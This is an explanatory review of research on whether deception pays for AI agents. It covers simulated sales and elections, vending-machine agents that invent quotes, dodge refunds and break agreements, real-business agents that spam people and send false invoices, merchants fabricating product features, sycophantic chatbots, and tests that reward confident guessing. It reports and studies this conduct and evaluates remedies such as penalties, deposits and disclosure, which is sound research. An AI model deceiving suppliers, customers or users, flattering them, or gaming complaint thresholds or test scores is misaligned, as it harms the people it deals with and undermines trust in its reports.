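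The headline election figures also come from different runs. The 4.9-point gain in votes is from a Llama run, while the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation and 12.5 per cent rise in populist language are from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. In the Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent, from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent of speeches, and populist language rose by 8.5 per cent. The headline therefore understates the rise in disinformation that accompanied the 4.9-point gain and overstates the rise in populist language. The social media figures in the summary all come from one run.

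That run is the strongest evidence in the paper. Qwen's invented numbers nearly tripled as its posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but with fewer invented numbers, so gaining popularity did not require invented numbers. The check is also a rough measure of deception, because it counts true numbers from outside the article as invented and misses lies without numbers.

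The sales results suggest that deception contributed little to success. In Llama's run with comments, GPT-4o flagged 2.60 per cent of the trained model's pitches. Even if all of these won their comparisons, rather than the half expected by chance, they would add 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, far less than the 5.9 points Llama gained. Most of the gain must have come from pitches GPT-4o did not flag, although some of these may have contained exaggerations it missed.

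El and Zou also tested this version of Llama on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent), people said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. The choices came from only 38 people and covered 49 products, so the result is less certain than if it came from 925 independent judgments. If pitches were misleading at the rate GPT-4o found, only one or two of the 49 would have been misleading. The test therefore shows that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but it provides little evidence about whether people reward deception.

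El and Zou repeated the simulations with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of a life story. Misleading sales pitches became more common in all four runs, as they had with the original audience. Across the eight runs with both audiences, the increases ranged from about 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Disinformation in elections did not rise on average with the new audience. In the terms of the Price equation, the covariance between selling success and misleading pitches seems to be positive but small here.

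### Running a vending machine

Agents in these two studies only write messages, whereas in *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated business. It starts with $500 and one vending machine, and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the final balance, and a good human strategy could reach about $63,000. In an "arena" version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

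Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, lied to suppliers, customers and rivals in simulations in early 2026. Claude World, a fan site, reports that the model got a 40 per cent discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else. The model also listed the refunds it had avoided among its successes. In the arena, according to Futurism, it directed rivals to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

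Results from later models can be used to test whether the most deceptive agents earn the most. The balances below come from the solo test, as reported on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct, solo or in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
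| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, ignored refund requests, broke agreements |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke agreements with rivals, but less often than Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

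All the models in the table behaved badly in some way, and their earnings had no obvious relation to how dishonest they were. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories to use in negotiations and still earned the least. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 is much smaller than the leaderboard's margins of error, which are more than $1,000 for each model. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of them, with $15,515.

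Deceptive models have repeatedly lost in the arena. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices and refunding its customers, although it joined price-fixing agreements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and was the only agent to propose price-fixing, but finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports that in a later set of games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals, while the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke two.

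Andon Labs found no sign that Opus 4.8 deceived anyone, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes when negotiating. Honesty can explain at most part of that gap, because Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes many ordinary failures. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its prices high even when sales stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Opus 4.7's invented quotes may account for some of the difference in supplier prices, so honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 money in negotiations.

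These models differ in many abilities as well as in their willingness to lie, and Andon Labs has not published a count of lies that would allow a fair ranking. A better experiment would run one model many times, with lying blocked in half the runs. The existing results show that capable agents often lie to suppliers when they are told to make money, but they don't show how much the agents gain by lying.

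### From simulated customers to real ones

Some agents say in their reasoning that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were not real. It might behave better with real customers, or it might find other excuses.

Agents running real businesses have been much less successful so far. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much spam that one of them complained publicly.

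The seven agents together earned nothing. The researchers cancelled the false invoices immediately, so it is unknown whether any of the strangers would have paid. Deception was not the only reason for failure, since most of the agents spent most of their time asleep. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also has agents run real businesses. Eight of those it lists had made zero to four sales each, and all eight had lost money. A high balance in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the same tactics would work on real customers.

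### Victims that cannot respond

The simulations that seem to favour deception give the victims almost no way to respond. In Ying and colleagues' simulation, the client never learns that the winner lied, and the winner never has to do the work. In El and Zou's, shoppers choose a product but never receive it. In the vending arena, customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so an agent that refuses refunds probably loses few sales. The business year in the arena also has a known end, after which a good reputation has no value.

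El and Zou argue that simulated customers may become more realistic as people let AI assistants do their shopping. That would make their results more relevant, at least for a single purchase. But unlike the simulated audience, a shopping assistant can record which sellers' products matched their descriptions. El and Zou also suggest that real users might penalise invented claims.

Rival agents in the vending arena have some power, since they can start a price war or report unfair behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to fix prices because it thought this was risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that refuses only because it fears a penalty has no reason to refuse when there is no penalty, but the conscience in Frank's theory would still restrain an agent that had one.

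Even a modest penalty might change the result of the bidding experiment. On the nine new tasks, Qwen won every contract with a deceptive strategy and 67 per cent with the strategy meant to be honest. Suppose all contracts are worth the same, lying saves no work, and clients refuse to pay when they discover a lie. The two strategies would earn the same if clients discovered a third of the deceptive strategy's lies and never penalised the other strategy. The clothing brand in the example would discover the junior developer's lie every time, because its shop would not be ready on day 14.

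## Market experiments in which AI agents face ratings, penalties or disclosure

Other researchers have given the victims of AI agents, or the site that hosts the market, a way to respond. In the mildest case, customers can recognise a seller that cheated them before. Stronger measures lower a seller's rating after complaints or confiscate a deposit if the seller lies. The most far-reaching measure lets customers see, before they hire an agent, what goal its owner gave it.

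### Customers that remember, but choose by price

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for expert services such as repairs or medical treatment. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, played four experts and four consumers. Each consumer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth 10. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either kind of problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only small problems. Experts posted a price for each treatment. A consumer who hired an expert had to accept whatever treatment the expert chose, and a consumer who hired nobody got 1.6.

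An expert that cares only about money gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Consumers seemed to expect this when the agents met only once. They hired only experts with instructions to maximise the joint payoff of expert and consumer, whose prices were very low. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered the other experts' prices too, and most consumers began to hire them.

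In some of these longer simulations, each expert kept the same label throughout, so consumers could avoid an expert that had left their problem unsolved. In others, the labels changed every round. The table shows results with and without fixed labels, along with figures from an earlier experiment with people.

| Experts | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Consumer's income per round | Expert's income per round |
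|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated aim | 100% → 87% | 1.6 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| AI, maximise own payoff | 100% → 100% | 2.5 → 0.9 | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| AI, care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 5.6 → 4.4 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| AI, maximise joint payoff | 6% → 3% | 6.2 → 6.4 | −0.8 → −1.1 |
| People | 73% → 64% | 1.2 → 0.9 | 2.4 → 2.7 |

Fixed labels helped consumers when the experts had no stated aim but hurt them when the experts were selfish. In the second case, consumers paid an average of 4.1 for a treatment that worked half the time. Their expected return from hiring an expert was 5 − 4.1 = 0.9, less than the 1.6 they would have got by not hiring, yet they hired in 78 per cent of cases.

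Erlei and Meub explain that consumers chose experts mostly by price. An expert with any customers typically had about three of the four, compared with 1.5 in the human markets, so a low-priced expert could keep its customers while cheating most of them. Selfish experts had little reason to protect a reputation because they knew the market would end after round 16, but that doesn't explain why consumers kept returning to them.

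The consumers also overlooked how prices affected an expert's incentives. In some versions, the expert had to charge the price of the treatment it gave. Prices of 5 and 9 then earn an expert 3 from either treatment, so it gains nothing by giving the wrong one. With prices of 4 and 7, it earns 2 from the cheap treatment and only 1 from the expensive one. In single meetings, all consumers hired experts whose prices averaged 4 and 7, and none hired those whose prices averaged 5 and 9. Both groups of experts mostly cheated, so the consumers were right to avoid the second group. But an honest expert could not have won these customers by setting prices that removed its incentive to cheat.

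The experts' instructions affected their honesty far more than fixed labels did. Experts instructed to maximise the joint payoff rarely withheld a treatment, but they charged so little that they lost money. A firm would have no reason to give its agents this instruction unless it also raised their prices.

### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace can go further and reduce the sales of sellers that draw complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested such a penalty on AI merchants that wrote product listings. They took the products from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, and could add other features to its listing. The researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it.

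Before testing the penalty, the researchers told merchants to list only features their products really had. Across four models under competitive pressure, the fabrication rate was still 63 to 80 per cent. But this instruction conflicted with the merchants' other orders. In one version of the pressure, they were told that beating competitors was their only objective, and in another, to ignore "generic disclaimers". The result therefore shows that a request for honesty achieves little when the owner also demands sales above all else, but it doesn't show how the models would behave without that demand.

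Merchants rarely invented features when their products differed from their rivals', but often did when many competed to sell nearly the same thing. When products have the same features, a merchant can stand out only by claiming extra ones.

Yang and colleagues found that AI shoppers preferred listings with invented features. They showed four models an honest listing and a copy with invented features added. Gemma 3, a Google model, chose the copy 80 per cent of the time when it had one invented feature and 90 to 99 per cent when it had several. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 almost always did.

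These shoppers were credulous, but they also had nothing to check the claims against. If two products cost the same and one is listed with extra features, a buyer loses nothing by choosing it, even if it suspects most of the extras are false. The buyer has reason to avoid that product only if it knows the seller's record, or treats implausible claims as a sign that the seller may be lying about other things too.

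The penalty is meant for a marketplace that cannot verify claims and sees only complaints. After each round, a seller's reputation falls by:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance τ covers complaints that buyers make by mistake. If 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain, Yang and colleagues set τ at 7.5 per cent. A seller then faces no penalty if 7 per cent of its buyers complain, but if 17.5 per cent complain, it is penalised for the excess 10 percentage points. Sellers regain reputation gradually, and those with a poor reputation sell less.

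The λ term makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess as one with no reputation. The researchers assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it misleads them. They did not measure the size of this effect, so a real marketplace would have to estimate λ from its own audits.

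Honest sellers kept all their sales under the penalty with the allowance. They kept 89 per cent when the researchers removed the allowance from their formula, and 91 per cent under a strong penalty that was simply proportional to complaints.

### Why the penalty alone did not make merchants honest

Merchants that faced the penalty and received a neutral reminder to review their work fabricated about as much as merchants that faced no penalty. Yang and colleagues then added a different note whenever a merchant's reputation fell, telling the merchant that its last change was hurting its sales and that it should reverse that change. Fabrication dropped, but rose again as soon as the reputation recovered.

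Keeping a version of the note in the merchant's memory made the improvement last. Compared with the rate for merchants that had only the neutral reminder and no penalty, the fabrication rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower in Gemma and Llama, the two models that had invented the most, and 17 and 34 points lower in the other two. Telling merchants in every round that false claims would damage their reputation helped much less. They often mentioned the rule in their reasoning but still invented about half of the features they added.

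Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after a merchant has lost reputation. But the note is an instruction to undo the last change and not repeat it, so a merchant that obeyed without caring about sales would also have stopped fabricating. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to give the same note to merchants whose reputation had not fallen.

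A penalty can affect which agents spread even if the agents don't respond to it. A merchant that keeps lying sells less, so its owner has a reason to replace it or add a note like this one. The experiment did not include owners who could do either.

### When complaints become noise

A calculating seller can lie just enough to keep its complaints within the allowance. If buyers complain by mistake 5 per cent of the time and the allowance is 7.5 per cent, the researchers' formula gives the following limits for a seller that reaches every buyer:

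| Misled buyers who complain | Fabrication rate that goes unpunished |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% | 100% |

At the last of these rates, a seller that invents every feature it adds draws no more complaints than the marketplace allows, so the penalty never applies. Reducing the allowance would risk penalising honest sellers for other people's mistakes. The method therefore suits products whose faults buyers notice. It would be of little use for an AI agent's legal or financial advice if most clients never learned that the advice was bad.

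The language models could not find these limits themselves. When the researchers told merchants to lie as much as the allowance permitted, the merchants exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47 to 77 per cent, and lost reputation. A more capable agent might do better, especially if its owner could test different amounts of lying under several names.

### Deposits that guarantee a claim

A seller can also put down a deposit that it loses if a claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such deposits in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, while the marketplace fixed the prices. An honest seller and an undetected cheat each earn what they would in the delegation game.

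| Sale | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, described honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, described as high | 6 | −4 |
| The same, but the buyer claims the deposit | −2 | 3 |

The deposit is 8, and claiming it costs the buyer 1. If buyers claim it with probability p, a false sale earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the 4 from an honest sale when p is above a quarter. Buyers have good reason to claim, since it turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 3. An honest seller gets the deposit back, so the guarantee costs it nothing. The deposit is therefore a signal that only dishonest sellers pay for, as the trade-off account of honesty requires.

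Lei and colleagues compared a market that had only ratings with one that had ratings and optional deposits:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of misdescribed goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Misdescribed goods as a share of all sales | 13% | 3% |
| Honest sales of high-quality goods | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

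Sellers as a group earned more with deposits, mainly because they made more high-quality goods. They came close to the most they could have earned honestly, which was about 1,700.

The comparison is not a fair test of ratings, though, because buyers had far more money than they needed to buy everything on offer. They bought it all, including goods from sellers with bad ratings, so no seller ever lost business because of a bad rating. Sellers that cared only about profit would have lied about every item, and together they could have earned 5,400. Even without deposits, GPT-4o sellers were much more honest than their incentives warranted.

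The reported totals also imply that no seller lost a deposit. Each of the 14 remaining false sales earned the seller the full 6 and cost the buyer the full 4. In each case, either the seller must have offered no deposit or the buyer must have failed to claim it. If buyers had refused to buy supposedly high-quality goods without a deposit, they would have removed most of the remaining profit from lying.

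### How far the deposit result can be trusted

Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times, with one model that is now old, and the results varied widely. In another set of figures for the ratings-only market, sellers listed an average of 132 misdescribed items per run, almost three times as many as in the comparison above.

The researchers also opened a channel where sellers could talk to each other, and posted bad financial news there. With the channel and ratings but no deposits, false sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, compared with 14 in the market with deposits but no channel. Something about the channel seems to have changed the sellers' behaviour at least as much as deposits did.

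| News posted to sellers | False sales, ratings only | False sales, ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher marketplace fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment they could not afford | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Deposits made little difference after news of a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits work less well when competition reduces the profit from honest sales. That is plausible, since a seller that earns less from honest sales gives up less by cheating. However, the marketplace fixed all prices, so the price war existed only in the message. The result shows that a few sentences can change how GPT-4o responds to a penalty, but it doesn't show what happens when honest profits actually fall.

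In interviews during the ratings-only simulation, every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods if the current round were the last and its reputation were about to be deleted. This fits the theory of deals with a known end date. But the question was hypothetical, and the sellers' instructions made profit their only goal. They also restarted with a clean reputation about 11 times per run, so the ease of getting a new identity affected their behaviour as well as their interview answers.

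*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that tested similar deposits with human buyers. It involved 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. AI sellers deceived these buyers too, and deposits on the sellers' claims limited the deception. Evidence from human buyers is a useful addition because people may differ from GPT-4o in how willing they are to trust a guarantee. But the two studies share a researcher and a design, so neither independently confirms the other.

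### Showing customers what an agent is for

Unlike deposits and penalties, which take effect after a lie, disclosure lets customers avoid a likely liar in advance. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested disclosure with people who played for real money. The expert market was the same kind as in the GPT-5.1 simulations, but each expert served customers only once, so reputation could not help.

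He began with a market that had no rules against cheating and no disclosure, comparing human experts with AI experts instructed to maximise their owner's payoff. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024), gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Most human experts were honest, although about 30 per cent intended to cheat at least one customer. Customers were warier of the AI, with 44 to 50 per cent hiring it and 66 per cent hiring a human. Yet each group of four AI experts earned between 5.2 and 10.0, depending on the data available to the model, while four humans earned 3.2.

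Erlei then let human experts do the work themselves or delegate it to Claude. In some versions, Claude always maximised the expert's payoff. In others, the expert could choose from four settings, including one for fairness between expert and customer and one for the largest joint payoff. Most experts delegated, and a small majority of them chose a setting that took the customer's payoff into account.

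Customers always saw whether an expert had delegated, but only some saw the AI's objective. The next table shows how the choices of customers who hired an expert depended on whether they saw the objective.

| Rules in the market | Chose a selfish AI: hidden → disclosed | Chose a joint-payoff AI: hidden → disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% → 11% | 20% → 58% |
| Experts must charge for the treatment they give | 49% → 14% | 15% → 44% |
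| Experts must solve the problem | 25% → 9% | 27% → 41% |

When objectives were hidden, the selfish AI attracted customers with low prices. In the market without rules, it charged 5 for a treatment that worked half the time, so a customer could expect to gain nothing. The joint-payoff AI asked 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. If it treated and charged honestly, customers could expect to gain 4, but they could not know that until they saw its objective.

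These prices allow a rough estimate of the trust premium. The selfish AI made 3 from each customer, and an honest joint-payoff AI would make 2. For every 100 customers who hired someone, selfish AIs would therefore earn 159 in total when objectives were hidden and 33 when they were disclosed. Joint-payoff AIs would earn 40 and 116 respectively. With disclosure, the honest type gained enough customers to earn far more in total than the selfish type, despite making less on each deal.

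Average earnings for the whole market show who benefited from disclosure:

| AI available to experts | Objective | Customers who hired an expert | Average customer income | Average expert income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of objectives | Disclosed | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Choice of objectives | Hidden | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Selfish only | Disclosed | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Selfish only | Hidden | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

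Letting experts choose a kinder objective for their AI had little effect when customers could not see that objective. Experts as a group earned the most when they could use only a selfish AI and its objective was hidden from customers, so they might oppose a disclosure rule even though it would help honest experts. This conflict disappeared when experts had to charge for the treatment they gave, and experts also earned the most when they could choose the AI's objective and it was fully disclosed.

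Disclosure also helped human experts when the only AI on offer was selfish. In the market without rules, 20 per cent of customers chose a human when the AI's objective was hidden, and 53 per cent did when it was disclosed. Customers were therefore reacting more to the AI's objective than to its being a machine.

### What made the disclosure believable

Customers had good reason to believe the objective they saw because Erlei showed them the expert's actual setting, which the expert could not misreport or change afterwards. The experts also did not know that customers might see it, so they had no reason to choose a kind objective just to look good.

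In an ordinary market, a selfish expert could falsely claim to use a fair AI. Erlei expects customers to treat such unregulated disclosures as cheap talk, which would return the market to the hidden condition. The experiment thus supports the theory that visible restraint wins business, but only the researcher's disclosure made the restraint visible. For real agents, a regulator or an outside host would have to do this, for instance with the digital fingerprints discussed earlier.

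Customers also need the agent to follow its stated objective, and to understand what that objective permits. In simulations with Claude playing both sides, Claude with the fairness setting still gave the cheap treatment for about half of all big problems under one set of rules. When experts had to solve every problem, Claude with the joint-payoff setting overcharged customers 92 per cent of the time, because moving money from customer to expert leaves the joint payoff unchanged. An agent can follow a well-meaning instruction exactly and still cheat the customer, so a trustworthy label would have to describe how the agent behaves as well as what its owner asked for.

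## Deployed AI systems: what users and tests reward

AI developers train many versions of a model and release the ones they judge best, based partly on what users seem to like and partly on scores in standard tests. Both criteria can favour deception, because people often enjoy hearing that they are right, and most tests give marks for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

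In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. Flattery is deceptive when it makes people overrate their own ideas and increases use of the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its replies and making the kinds that score well more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had limited flattery.

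Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups. These users seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update.

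OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users had complained publicly, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that week that several journalists had contacted him about it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

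Both sides of the dispute can cite this episode. Users rewarded flattery in their immediate ratings, much as simulated audiences did in some of El and Zou's training runs, and OpenAI released a less honest product as a result. Within days the flattery had become an embarrassment, and OpenAI removed it. The ratings may have differed from the later reaction partly because users rate one reply at a time. A single compliment might be deserved, but someone who gets the same praise for every idea learns that it means nothing.

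The episode is weaker evidence that reputation generally limits flattery. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring, or say whether any users left. The flattery was also sudden and extreme, so people noticed it. A gradual increase might have drawn far fewer complaints.

### Do people prefer an AI that takes their side?

Milder flattery was common both before and after the update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. They gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

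Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering AI rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest.

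However, the comparison was with an AI that took the opposite side. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but not how a balanced adviser would have done. Participants also had only one conversation each, and they could say they would return without having to do so.

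Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering AI, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45.4 per cent chose the neutral or challenging AI, so a market might have room for both flattering and candid products.

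### Three weeks with a flattering AI

A reputation takes time to form, and users might tire of flattery once they know an AI better. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it 12 times over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user had taken or was considering an unwise step, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so uncritical support could do harm.

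Users of the flattering AI consistently found it more helpful and understanding than users of the neutral AI found theirs, and their sense of being understood grew faster. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group).

Three weeks may be too short for bad advice to go visibly wrong. The study also can't show whether people would have come back by choice, because the researchers paid them for each session and gave them a bonus for completing all 12. About the same proportion of people dropped out with each AI.

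Even when flattery does harm, users may not blame the AI. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with a more flattering and a less flattering chatbot. They felt they improved more with the less flattering one, but did not rate it significantly more helpful or reliable. One participant who did worse with the flattering chatbot blamed their own poor questions. Another rated the less flattering chatbot as unreliable because it had rejected the participant's mistaken theory. Both judgements favoured the flattering chatbot, so a reputation based on them would reward flattery over honesty.

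Warning users may not be enough to prevent the harm. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering AI but did not reduce its effect on them.

### How much flattery is too much

There is also evidence that people don't want unlimited flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people who made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with an ordinary AI and others with one told to flatter more. Even the ordinary AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the option the user leaned towards than against it.

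People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although this difference was small enough that it could more easily be due to chance. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' participants, they knew their answer might determine which AI they got later.

| Study | Flattering AI compared with | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that condemned the user's actions | The flattering AI |
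| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a challenging one | The flattering AI |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary, mildly flattering AI | The ordinary AI |

These results are compatible if people like some support but not much more than current models give. The subject probably matters too, since someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy, while someone making an investment wants accurate advice. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test an AI that flattered less than the ordinary one, so their results don't show that a fully candid model would win customers.

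They also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in flattery over time. If the market strongly rewarded ever more flattery, newer models should flatter more. But developers may have been training against it since the GPT-4o episode, so market pressure to flatter could still exist.

Developers can also train directly on what keeps people coming back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an A/B test of this approach on a working chatbot, with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points but did not change how long they spent chatting. The training also made users more appreciative and less inclined to disagree. Either a more useful chatbot or a more agreeable one would have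 these effects, so a developer that looked only at these figures could reward flattery without knowing it.

### How tests reward guessing

Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and publish the scores to attract customers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Guessing can earn a model marks in the same way, but a wrong guess can be a confident false statement, known as a hallucination.

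Suppose two models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The honest model answers "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The bluffer guesses 40 times, gets 10 right and scores 70, although it also makes 30 false statements. If the test deducts a point for each error, the honest model still scores 60, but the bluffer falls to 40.

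In general, if p is the chance of being right and each error costs L points, guessing pays when p − L(1 − p) is above zero, or:

p > L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile at any chance of success. With a penalty of one point, it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 75 per cent.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored higher because it had slightly more right answers.

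Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows results per 100 questions before and after this change. The wrong-answer counts were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|
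| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The remedy removed at least a third of each model's errors. It would have lowered all four models' scores on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but raised them on one that also penalises errors.

The models could also decline to answer without the remedy. When the question offered half a mark for "I don't know", which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, GPT-5's score on the penalty scale rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But the models remained overconfident. At the equivalent of a three-point penalty, all four scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have beaten them.

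Users can't easily tell which answers are guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 per cent of models' wrong answers gave no sign of doubt. Doubt was a useful warning when it appeared, since 64 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, but 40 per cent of unhedged answers were wrong too.

These results show that a more honest model can score lower on tests, but not that developers have rejected honest models for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, so something other than these scores must be rewarding reliability.

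### Have the tests changed?

Most of the best-known tests still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among those that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular tests for their 2026 article and found that the vast majority marked answers only as right or wrong.

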